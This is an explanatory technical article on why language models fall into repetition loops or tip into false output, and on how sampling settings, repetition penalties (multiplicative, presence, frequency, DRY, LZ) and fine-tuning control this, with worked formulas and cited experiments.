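# Repetition penalties and fine-tuning as controls on looping and tipping in deployed language models

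## How language models fall into loops, and where they can be stopped

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Sometimes the model gets stuck repeating a phrase until it reaches its length limit. Sometimes its output changes partway through from an acceptable answer to a false or harmful one, and does not change back. The people who build and run these systems mostly respond either by changing how the model chooses words during generation, usually by penalising words already in the text, or by training the finished model further to make the bad continuation less likely.

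### From scores to words

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. At each step the model reads all the text so far, including its own output, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit set by the operator.

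Softmax usually includes a dial, the temperature. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities alone. Lower values exaggerate the gaps between tokens and higher values flatten them.

Suppose a model has written "The harbour closed because of the" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, has a vocabulary of only five tokens. With invented logits, the probabilities are as follows.

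| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 4 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 42.9% | 66.5% |
| ice | 3 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| strike | 2 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| fog | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 0 |
| parade | 0 | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 5.8% | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "storm", so the same input gives the same output every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This occasionally produces "parade", which does little harm in a vocabulary of five, but a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their small probabilities add up. Most samplers therefore exclude the least likely tokens before drawing.

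Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, "storm" and "ice" reach only 87.0%, so the sampler also keeps "strike" and rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1, the threshold here is 6.4%, and the same three tokens remain. The threshold rises when the model is confident and falls when it is not, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) gives as the main idea of the method. Top-k, a cruder rule, keeps a fixed number of tokens whatever their probabilities.

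### Why the most probable text is bad text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that greedy decoding, or something close to it, produces poor open-ended text, even though it follows the model's own estimate of what comes next. The study of looping largely starts from this paper. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row.

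Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages met that test, compared with 0.28% of human text. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, gave 28.94% with 16 candidates. Top-p sampling, which the paper introduced as "nucleus sampling", gave 0.36% with p at 0.95. Sampling from the full distribution gave 0.22%, but that text was close to gibberish. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the rate for top-k sampling, with k at 40, from 0.78% to 8.86%.

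Holtzman and colleagues reported that a language model assigns human text a much lower probability per token than beam-search output. Repetition is therefore unlikely to arise because greedy decoding and beam search miss good, non-repetitive text that the model considers even more probable. A better search for probable text would lead further away from human writing. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary prose regularly uses less predictable words. If so, larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective were unlikely to fix the repetition.

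### How a loop feeds itself

The same paper also reports that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. This held for nearly all the phrases tested, including random ones. Every token the model chooses is added to its context, so once the model has repeated itself, it computes its next probabilities from text that already contains a repetition.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times in the context, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. This let them compare, for example, the probability of the second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges." with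 that of the first.

In all three collections, a single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. As copies accumulated, the average probability rose almost continuously, then levelled off. The share of tokens that had both risen in probability and become the model's top choice followed the same pattern. Greedy decoding always picks the top choice, so it will reproduce these tokens. The effect also appeared with random strings, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense.

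Sentences that were probable to begin with rose in probability faster and reached their ceiling after only a few copies. This makes greedy decoding prone to loops, because it is designed to produce probable sentences. In one of the paper's examples, the model describes a lunar crater, arrives at "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and from then on writes only that sentence. Human authors rarely do this. In Wikitext-103, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. The researchers inserted the copies by hand, so their curves show what happens once repetition has started, not how often a model starts repeating on its own. The model was also small by present standards and had no chatbot training.

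In the harbour example, suppose that several copies of "The harbour closed because of the storm" have raised the logit of "storm" from 4 to 8 and left the others unchanged. At temperature 1, "storm" now has a probability of 99.0%, and "ice" has dropped to 0.7%. Top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 each keep only "storm", so the sampler can't choose anything else. If the same is true at every position in the sentence, the loop has locked.

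The usual explanation for the copying is a kind of attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that make B more likely when A reappears in a text where B followed A earlier. A rival explanation is repetition in the training text. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the dispute had lacked uniform measurements across a broad set of independently trained models. There may be more than one mechanism. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a cruder kind of repetition early in training, in which attention collapses onto near-empty tokens such as line breaks without a repeated phrase to trigger it.

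Models newer than GPT-2 still loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports looping in all four models tested from Gemma 4, Google's family of openly downloadable models. The researchers used the default settings (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, top-k 64, no penalty) and asked for long factual lists. The smallest model looped in 7 of 8 attempts at naming the 88 constellations. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in 5 of 8 attempts at listing the episodes of *The Wire* when its reasoning mode was on, and in none when it was off. These are the worst cases on prompts that the researchers chose because they tend to cause trouble, so they are weak evidence of how often the models loop in everyday use.

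Larger models seem to loop less. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports that loop rates fell as models grew, but that models of 70 and 120 billion parameters still produced verbatim loops. The pessimism of 2019 about scale therefore looks partly right, though both of these models were run in compressed form, which tends to make repetition worse.

### Loops, collapsed lists and shifts in meaning

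The crater sentence is a *verbatim loop*, in which the model keeps repeating the same string of tokens. It is the easiest failure to detect, because a program only has to compare the end of the text with what comes just before it. Lazaridis and colleagues call it a tight loop, and count one when a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output.

The constellation lists failed differently. In one of them, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans, a minor southern constellation. This is a *soft loop*, a list that keeps its format while its entries repeat a single answer. No two lines are identical because each has a new number, so the detector has to strip out the list markers to find the repetition.

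Models that reason at length before answering can fall into a doom loop, which is related to both looping and tipping. The model keeps returning to the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens, in different words, without settling it. The output often ends in plain repetition.

*Tipping in meaning* need not involve repetition. "Tipping" here means a sudden change, within one response or conversation, from one type of output to another that then persists. A single wrong sentence followed by a return to correct ones would not count. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have written a series of papers on tipping in meaning. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) describes a response that is correct for a while and then turns misleading or wrong without the user noticing. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad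 tipping in AI* (2026) uses the shape of the Earth as a test case, in which GPT-2 may first state that the Earth is round and later switch to stating that it is flat.

Individual words are a poor guide to a change in meaning. "The Earth is not flat" contains the word "flat" but means the opposite of "The Earth is flat". In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) distinguish tipping between tokens from tipping between the meanings of phrases and sentences, and observe that the second can be harder to detect. They also report tipping under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, so an unlucky random choice of token cannot be the general cause.

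The idea of an attractor, from the mathematics of changing systems, connects these failures. A marble that rolls into a bowl settles at the bottom, and a small push will not get it out. In generated text, an attractor is a pattern that becomes more likely to continue once it has started. The sentence measurements of Xu and colleagues show a verbatim loop behaving this way. Johnson and Huo apply the idea to meaning, with "basins" of similar content in place of identical strings. They count repetitive output among the undesirable outputs a model can tip into, so on their view a loop is a special case of tipping. Looping and tipping still need separate evidence, because a model can leave a verbatim loop and go on making the same false claim in new words.

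### Two places to intervene

Some loops come from ordinary software bugs, and the remedy is to fix the code. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists several such bugs in his advice on debugging repetition: code that appends the whole response to the context again, a missing marker for the start of the assistant's turn, and a stopping rule that doesn't check for the end token. When the code is sound and the model still loops, developers and operators can intervene at two points.

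One place to stop a loop is token selection, the step between computing the logits and choosing a token. Temperature and top-p operate there, and so do repetition penalties. Most of these penalties lower the scores of tokens that have appeared before, while DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") lowers the scores of tokens that would extend a copy of earlier text. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. An operator can switch a penalty on or off for each request if the serving software offers the setting.

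The other is post-training, which covers all training after the initial stage of learning to predict text. The developer changes the weights by fine-tuning on examples of good output, by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The new weights produce different logits, before any sampling takes place. Post-training requires access to the weights and a training run, and the result applies to every later conversation.

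Repetition penalties and fine-tuning are both external controls in the sense that someone adds them to an already trained model without changing its architecture. Fine-tuning does change the weights, which are internal to the model, but it leaves the layers, the attention mechanism and the feeding of each chosen token back into the context as they were. This matters to Johnson and Huo, who accept in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* that training can push good and bad content far enough apart to prevent tipping on a given subject. But they argue that the competition between the two inside the attention mechanism remains, so a new subject or a hostile prompt could cause tipping again. The models they tested in that paper had between 124 and 410 million parameters; a few months later Huo and Johnson included one with 12 billion.

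## How repetition penalties are calculated

Repetition penalties use short formulas that differ in how much they lower a token's logit and how much ordinary writing they penalize.

### Dividing the logits of used tokens

The penalty that most open-source software offers comes from Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but it leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling will occasionally return a wrong city. Their compromise was to decode almost greedily while discounting every token the model had already generated:

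$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(u_i/(T \cdot I_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(u_j/(T \cdot I_j)\right)}$$

Here $I_i$ equals a constant θ if token $i$ is already in the generated text, and 1 if it isn't. Setting θ to 1 switches the penalty off. Keskar and colleagues found that a θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthfulness and lack of repetition. They also noted that the method works only if the model has learned a sufficiently reliable distribution. Otherwise, the token that replaces a penalized one may be a poor choice.

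The formula has a flaw. Dividing by a number above 1 moves any logit towards zero, which lowers a positive logit but raises a negative one. At θ = 1.3, a logit of −1 becomes −0.77, and the token grows more likely because it has already appeared. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traces the correction to December 2019, when Patrick von Platen reported the problem to Hugging Face, whose Transformers library is a standard toolkit for running language models. His fix treats the two signs differently:

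$$u_i' = \begin{cases} u_i/\theta & \text{if } u_i \ge 0 \\ \theta\, u_i & \text{if } u_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

According to the copy of the source posted by wassname (2026) in *hf transformers repetition penalty*, Hugging Face's code applies the repetition penalty, in the usual sense of the term, at most once per token, however often the token has occurred. It also counts tokens in the prompt, so a name that the user typed in the question carries a penalty in the answer.

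A repetition penalty also applies to almost everything else that ordinary prose reuses. NovelAI, a story-writing service, therefore exempts some tokens by default. Its *Repetition Penalty Whitelist* includes the comma, the colon, the line break, the digits 0 to 9, "the", "not", "his" and "her". Without such a list, a penalty strong enough to stop a loop also makes it harder for the model to end a clause or refer back to a character.

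### Subtracting from the logits

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from a used token's logit instead of rescaling it. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives both in one formula:

$$u_i' = u_i - \alpha_{\text{freq}}\, c_i - \alpha_{\text{pres}}\, [c_i > 0]$$

The count $c_i$ is the number of times the model has sampled token $i$ so far, and the bracket equals 1 if $c_i$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty therefore stays constant after a token's first use, while the frequency penalty grows with every use. OpenAI suggests coefficients of about 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition slightly. Values up to 2 suppress repetition strongly but can noticeably degrade the text, and negative values encourage repetition.

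Subtracting an amount $d$ from a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any unpenalised token by $e^{-d}$. A presence penalty of 1 cuts those odds to 37% of their original value, whether the token has appeared once or fifty times. A frequency penalty of 0.5 cuts them to 61% after one use and to 0.7% after ten.

A frequency penalty grows each time a token is repeated, which is useful against a loop but harmful in a long answer. If "the" occurs a hundred times, a penalty of 0.5 subtracts 50 from its logit, which effectively bans it. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a competition mathematics problem with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of 0.3. The model repeated one token until its penalty became too large, then repeated another, so the penalty broke each small loop but left the model in a larger cycle.

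### The arbitrary zero point

The multiplicative penalty has a stranger problem, which appears even with a three-token vocabulary. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and −1, and only A has appeared so far.

| | Token A (used) | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Probabilities | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Logits after θ = 1.3 | 1.54 | 1 | −1 |
| Probabilities after θ = 1.3 | 60.1% | 35.1% | 4.8% |
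| **Same logits plus 5** | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Probabilities | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Logits after θ = 1.3 | 5.38 | 6 | 4 |
| Probabilities after θ = 1.3 | 32.2% | 59.7% | 8.1% |

Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But with the same penalty applied, greedy decoding now chooses B instead of A, which it chose before the shift.

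At θ = 1.3, the repetition penalty divides a used token's positive logit by 1.3, which lowers it by 23%. If a used token A leads an unused token B by 1, A stays ahead when its logit is 2, because the penalty lowers it by only 0.46, but falls behind when its logit is 7, because the penalty lowers it by 1.62. A used token with a logit of zero would lose nothing. A presence penalty of 0.5 subtracts the same amount from any used token's logit, so it halves A's lead in both cases.

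Training doesn't determine where zero falls on the logit scale, because the training objective depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Two copies of a model could therefore differ by a constant in every logit and behave identically until someone applied the repetition penalty. Hollows calls each choice of the constant a *gauge*, a term from physics.

He tested the effect on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each model continued 200 passages from Wikipedia for 200 tokens under greedy decoding, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two runs agreed at all 40,000 positions. With θ at 1.3, they differed at 58% of positions on GPT-2 and at 92 to 96% on the other four models. A presence penalty of 1 produced no differences.

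Most of those differences follow from the first one. Once two runs differ in one token, they continue from different text and almost never match again, so the percentages do not mean that the shift directly changed nine in ten token choices. But the first difference came early, at a median position between 4 and 10 on four of the models and at 62 on GPT-2. A different continuation is not necessarily worse, since open-ended prose has no single correct next word.

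The shift of 5 was artificial, but released models differ in the same way. When Hollows checked the logits of tokens already in the text, 17% were positive on GPT-2 and 95% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model from Alibaba. A θ of 1.3 therefore multiplies most of these logits on GPT-2 and divides most of them on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Re-centring the logits of five such models on each model's own median changed between 71% and 97% of the greedy tokens, depending on the model. An operator who finds a good value of θ for one model has therefore learned little about the right value for another.

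### Damage to structured output

The arbitrary zero point mainly makes the setting's effect unpredictable in prose, but it can also make the output wrong where a format dictates the next character. JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, repeatedly requires the same braces, commas and quotation marks, and a penalty on used tokens lowers the score of each one.

Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON objects to fit 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields an object must contain. The share of valid outputs fell from 97% with no penalty to 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Most of the valid outputs at θ = 1.3 came from near-empty schemas with no required fields, where the model had little punctuation to get wrong. When he repeated the test in two other widely used programs for running models, validity at θ = 1.3 was 24% in vLLM and 29% in llama.cpp.

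The point at which a required token loses its place follows from the formula. Suppose the correct token has a positive logit $u$, has appeared before, and leads an unused runner-up by a gap $g$. The penalty puts the runner-up first exactly when

$$g < u\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

On StarCoder2-7B, another programming model, this condition predicted which choices would change with a balanced accuracy of 99.9% over nearly 49,000 positions. The less confident tokens failed first, because a confident token usually has a wide lead. Hollows had predicted that the most confident tokens would fail first.

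His claim that presence and frequency penalties are also immune to this corruption seems too strong. A presence penalty of 1 will still displace a closing brace that leads by less than 1, and a frequency penalty grows with every brace already written. His JSON experiments test only versions of the multiplicative penalty. Because presence and frequency penalties are subtracted from the logits, though, they do not depend on where the logits' zero point lies.

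### Penalising log-probabilities instead

Hollows proposes a small change: run softmax first, take the logarithm of each probability, and apply the penalty to that. Log-probabilities do not move when someone adds a constant to the logits. They are also never positive, so the formula always multiplies, and multiplying a log-probability by θ is the same as raising the probability to the power θ:

$$\log p_i \;\mapsto\; \theta \log p_i = \log p_i^{\,\theta}$$

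In the three-token example, token A's probability falls from 70.5% to 63.5%, then becomes 68.3% after rescaling to make the total 100%. The result is the same with or without the extra 5. Hugging Face's beam search has worked on log-probabilities since at least 2020, while its greedy and sampled decoding use raw logits. The `repetition_penalty` setting therefore already refers to two different calculations in the same library.

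The corrected penalty is much weaker at the same θ. To push token A below token B, θ would have to exceed the ratio of their log-probabilities, which is about 3.9. This ratio grows quickly as the model becomes more confident. In the harbour example from the previous section, several copies of the sentence raised "storm" to 99.0% and left "ice" at 0.7%, so the required θ would be about 480. Loops produce this kind of confident repetition, so the correction weakens the penalty most in the cases where an operator needs it.

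Hollows looked for the normalised setting that reduced repetition as much as a given raw one. For a raw θ of 1.1, the matching normalised value ranged from 1.74 to 6.63 across six of his seven models, and the seventh had no match. For a raw θ of 1.3, six of the seven had no match at any normalised value up to 10. At θ = 1.3 the normalised penalty restored JSON validity to 97%, but it also suppressed less repetition than the raw one. In a smaller test at settings matched for strength, both versions produced valid JSON every time, because the normalised penalty can't reach the strength at which the raw one fails.

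The remedy makes a setting independent of the zero point, but each model still needs its own calibration. Hollows recommends the subtractive penalties for stronger suppression. His experiments used greedy decoding and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models or to random sampling. The dependence on the zero point will carry over because it follows from the formula. He also surveyed source code and found the same sign-dependent penalty in twelve other programs, including Ollama, which applies it by default at 1.1.

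### How far back a penalty looks

Every penalty has a *look-back window*, the stretch of earlier text it takes into account. In llama.cpp the window is 64 tokens by default, roughly a short paragraph, while other software may use the whole context.

For the multiplicative and presence penalties, the window only determines which tokens count as used, but for the frequency penalty it also limits how large the penalty can get. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, note that no token can occur more than $W$ times in a window of $W$ tokens, so the penalty can never exceed $\alpha_{\text{freq}} W$. In a real loop the maximum is usually far lower. For example, "The harbour closed because of the storm." is eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. A 64-token window then holds eight copies of "storm", so with $\alpha_{\text{freq}} = 0.5$ the penalty on that word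 stops growing at 4, however long the loop runs. Over the full context, it would keep growing by 0.5 with each copy, which affects whether the loop can end.

A short window also misses long loops. If a model repeats a 100-token paragraph, a word that occurs once in the paragraph has left the 64-token window by the time the model reaches it again, so the sampler doesn't penalize it.

Hollows found that a short window made structured text worse. At θ = 1.3, llama.cpp's default window cut valid JSON to 12%, compared with 29% in his main run at the same θ. He attributes this to the penalty concentrating on the most recent tokens, which in JSON are largely the punctuation that the format requires next. He also found a bug in llama.cpp's window setting. According to the documentation, a value of −1 extends the window to the whole context, but the code converted it to 0, which switched the penalty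 off without warning.

### Acting on copied sequences

The word "the" is usually harmless, but inside a loop it is part of the repetition. A control that checks only single tokens can't distinguish the two cases. The alternative is to check whether the next token would continue a copy of earlier text.

*No-repeat n-gram blocking* bans repeated sequences of $n$ tokens, called n-grams. It assigns zero probability to any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. Suppose each word is one token. With $n$ at 4, once "because of the storm" has appeared, "storm" cannot follow "because of the" again. With $n$ at 2, an article could mention New York only once. Sebastian Raschka lists "New York" among the things aggressive repetition controls can damage, along with code, quotations and recurring field names.

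DRY replaces the ban with a penalty that starts small and grows with the length of the copy. For each candidate token, the sampler finds the longest sequence that both ends the current text and occurs earlier with that candidate right after it. If the sequence is $n$ tokens long, Weidmann and colleagues define the new logit as

$$u' = u - \lambda\, b^{\,n-a} \quad \text{if } n \ge a$$

and leave it unchanged if the match is shorter. The multiplier λ sets the initial strength, the base $b$ sets the rate of growth, and $a$ is the allowed length. In their main experiments λ was 0.8, $b$ was 1.75 and $a$ was 2, with a window of 1,024 tokens. At those settings, a match of two tokens costs the candidate 0.8, three cost 1.4, four cost 2.45 and six cost 7.5.

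If the harbour sentence has appeared once and the model has just written "The harbour closed because of the" a second time, those six tokens match the first copy. The penalty therefore lowers the logit of "storm" by 7.5, from 4 to −3.5. That is below even "parade" at 0, while "ice" and "strike" keep their original logits. If the model still finished the second copy and reached the same point in a third, the match would span fourteen tokens and the penalty would be about 660. Elsewhere, "storm" and "the" carry no penalty unless they would extend a match.

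### Sequence breakers

Some formats require exact repetition. In a play script, for example, each speech may begin with a line break, a character's name and a colon. DRY therefore has *sequence breakers*, tokens that a match can't extend back across. The usual defaults are the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves.

Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY with and without sequence breakers, using Qwen 2.5-7B on prompts that call for tables and dialogue. DRY penalised a structurally required token at 1.2% of generation steps with breakers and 28.4% without them. Removing the breakers also lowered a score for how closely the formatted output resembled the unpenalised model's from 0.94 to 0.61, where 1 means no difference. It reduced copying slightly further, but it also broke tables.

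Breakers also limit the size of the penalty. Chen and Wang show that if the longest stretch without a breaker in a repeating unit is $g$ tokens, no match can be longer than $g-1$. If a list keeps repeating one short line, with five tokens between line breaks, the match never exceeds four tokens and the penalty never exceeds 2.45, however many times the line repeats. Short lines and JSON records contain many breakers, which keeps the penalty small. Whether such a small penalty can end a loop depends on how strongly the model favours the next copy.

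### Charging by compressibility

Compression software also has to find stretches of data that have appeared before. The Lempel-Ziv family of methods, which dates from 1977, replaces each repeated stretch with a pointer that records its length and how far back the original is. Ginart and colleagues based the *LZ penalty* on the number of bits needed to encode these pointers.

They use a variant in which a pointer to a match of length $l$, found $d$ tokens back, costs $\log l + \log d + 1$ bits. Writing out a token in full costs $\log |V| + 1$ bits, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For each candidate, the sampler calculates how many bits the token would add to the compressed text. A token that continues a copy adds almost none, because the pointer only has to become one token longer. A token absent from the window needs writing out in full. After dropping terms that are the same for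 every candidate, the adjustment is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \log |V| & \text{if the token is not in the window} \\ \log \delta & \text{if it is there, } \delta \text{ tokens back, but continues no match} \\ \log\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{ld}\right) - 1 & \text{if it continues the match} \end{cases}$$

The sampler multiplies Δ by a strength α and adds the result to the logit, so the "penalty" is mostly a bonus for tokens that have not appeared recently. With base-2 logarithms, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a 512-token window and matches of up to 32 tokens, Δ ranges from about −1 to +17. At the strength of 0.15 that Ginart and colleagues chose, the adjustments to two tokens can differ by at most about 2.7 logits. Because the adjustment is additive, its effect does not depend on the logits' arbitrary zero point.

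A token that continues no match gradually recovers its score as its last use recedes, and it gets the full bonus once it leaves the window. In the final formula, the penalty grows little with the length of the match, although Ginart and colleagues describe it as growing quickly. Between a one-token match and a 32-token match, the third line changes by at most 1, or 0.15 logits after multiplication by α. Nearly all of the penalty's effect comes from the difference in score adjustment between a token that continues a copy and one that is new to the window. The LZ penalty therefore grows far less with match length than DRY's, which grows exponentially. It can also hinder intended repetition, and Ginart and colleagues give the example of a request to repeat the letter "a" 100 times.

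### The controls compared

In the growth column below, any look-back window is assumed to be fixed. Several of the side effects come from Weidmann and colleagues' comparison of typical failures.

| Control | What triggers it | How it grows | Ordinary text it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty (multiplicative) | The token has appeared, often including in the prompt | Does not grow with repeated use; its size depends on the logit's distance from zero | Punctuation, common words, JSON delimiters, names from the question |
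| Presence penalty | The token has appeared | Fixed after the first use | Any expected reuse, such as a term the answer has to keep mentioning |
| Frequency penalty | The token has appeared | By a fixed step with each use, up to a ceiling set by the window | Common words and formatting marks, increasingly so in long answers |
| No-repeat n-gram blocking | The token would complete an n-gram already in the text | A complete ban from the first repeat | Fixed phrases, full names, quotations, templates |
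| DRY | The token would extend an exact copy of at least the allowed length | Exponentially with the length of the copy, up to a ceiling set by breakers and the window | Refrains and exact quotations; tables and speaker labels if the breakers are badly chosen |
| LZ penalty | The token would continue a copy, or has appeared in the window | Very little with the length of the copy; fades as a token's last use recedes | Deliberate repetition, and recently used words in competition with new ones |

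## When a loop can be escaped: the mathematics of penalties

A penalty ends a loop only if it outweighs the model's tendency to produce the next copy, and that tendency grows as copies accumulate. In a preprint of October 2026, Chen and Wang consider a loop that has already started and work out whether the model can still leave it and how large the penalty has to be. Earlier theory mostly dealt with how likely repetition is to occur. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020), for instance, starts from a simplified generator in which each word depends only on the word before it.

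### The chance of one more copy

Generated text is usually hard to analyse because every random choice changes what the model reads next. A loop avoids this difficulty. While it continues, each next token is known in advance, and so is the text the model will read at every later step. If the text holds five copies of "The harbour closed because of the storm." followed by "The harbour", only "closed" continues the loop, and the sampler gives that token a definite probability. The penalties are also known, because the sampler calculates them from the same text.

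Let $Q_n$ be the probability that the sampler, with $n$ copies already in the text, completes another one without deviating. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the repeated unit. Starting from $k$ copies, the chance that the loop survives at least $m$ more is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \cdots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

The harbour sentence has eight tokens. If each token has a 99% chance of continuing the loop, the loop completes one more copy 92% of the time and ten more copies 45% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it completes ten more copies 92% of the time.

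A researcher can measure this without waiting for a real loop by pasting the copies into the context, running the model over them once, and reading off the probability of every token. When Chen and Wang checked the formula by random sampling, the sampled survival rate was 0.789 and the calculated rate was 0.786.

A position locks when the sampler gives the loop's token a probability of exactly 1, and the whole loop locks when every position in the unit does. Sampling from the full distribution never locks, because softmax leaves every token some probability. Such a loop may still never end. If the chance of leaving stays above a fixed floor, the loop is certain to end sooner or later, and a floor of 1% per copy means at most 99 further copies on average. But repetition reinforces itself, so the chance of leaving shrinks, and then everything depends on how fast. Suppose that the chance of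 leaving at copy $n$ were $1/n$, from the second copy onwards. Every loop would eventually end. If it were $1/n^2$, the survival product would be

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and half of all loops would run for ever, even though each copy offered a way out.

Leaving a loop deserves separate study from entering one, because a small change in the chance of staying can greatly change the chance of a long loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of a long loop by the product of two factors: the chance of entering it, and the chance of staying for one more step raised to the power of the number of steps. Halving the chance of entry halves the bound, but over 200 steps, lowering the chance of staying at each step from 99% to 98% reduces the chance of staying throughout from 13% to 1.8%.

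### How truncation removes the exit

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to keep improbable tokens from disrupting ordinary text. Inside a loop, however, the tokens that would end the repetition are also improbable, and discarding them makes a nearly certain continuation certain.

Chen and Wang give the exact condition. Write $q$ for the probability of the loop's next token and π for the top-p threshold. If π is above 1/2, the position locks exactly when

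$$q \ge \pi$$

Top-p keeps a token only if the tokens ranked above it have a combined probability below π. When the loop token's probability $q$ is at least π, and so more than 1/2, the loop token must rank first. Every other token then has a probability of at least π ranked above it, so the sampler drops them all. When $q$ is below π, either another token ranks first and stays, or the loop token ranks first and the second-ranked token stays with it. The threshold π has to exceed 1/2 because otherwise the loop token could reach it without ranking first. With π at 0.4, for example, a loop token at 0.45 could rank below another token at 0.5, and the sampler would keep only the other token.

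Min-p has a similar rule. With the usual fraction of 0.1, a position locks when the loop's token is more than ten times as probable as the next most probable token. Under greedy decoding, a position locks whenever the loop's token is the most probable one.

Lee and colleagues show that, under top-p, the chance of staying in the loop is the share of the *kept* probability that belongs to loop-continuing tokens. Flattening the model's distribution therefore doesn't necessarily help, because probability spread over thousands of alternatives that top-p then discards has no effect on that share. An alternative can lead out of the loop only if it is probable enough to survive truncation.

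Six years earlier, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved a related result in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*: a truncating sampler can run forever on a model that always stops when sampled in full. Their proof builds a small network that always gives the end token the lowest probability, so any sampler that drops even one token drops the end token. In practice, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, failed to stop within 500 tokens in 37.9% of greedy continuations. Welleck and colleagues proposed always keeping the end token among the candidates. This guarantees that the text ends, though it can still loop until the end token is sampled.

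Temperature also matters, but only if the software applies it before truncation. Hugging Face's Transformers does this by default, so a temperature of 0.7 lowers the probability that suffices for a lock under top-p 0.9 from 90% to 82.3%. In llama.cpp, temperature comes last. Changing it there can't create or undo a lock, because truncation has already determined which tokens remain.

Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, the server program of llama.cpp, lists default settings of 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p, with DRY and all three token penalties off. With these defaults, the sampler can pick only the loop's token once that token's probability reaches 95%, or once it is more than 20 times as probable as the next most likely token, and no repetition control counteracts this.

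### How strongly models favour the next copy

Whether these thresholds matter depends on how high $q$ climbs. Xu and colleagues measured this on one small model across 100 copies. Chen and Wang made the same measurement on eleven chat and reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They used 150 English and 150 Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, plus 22 handwritten units such as dialogue lines, list items and code, and repeated each up to 200 times.

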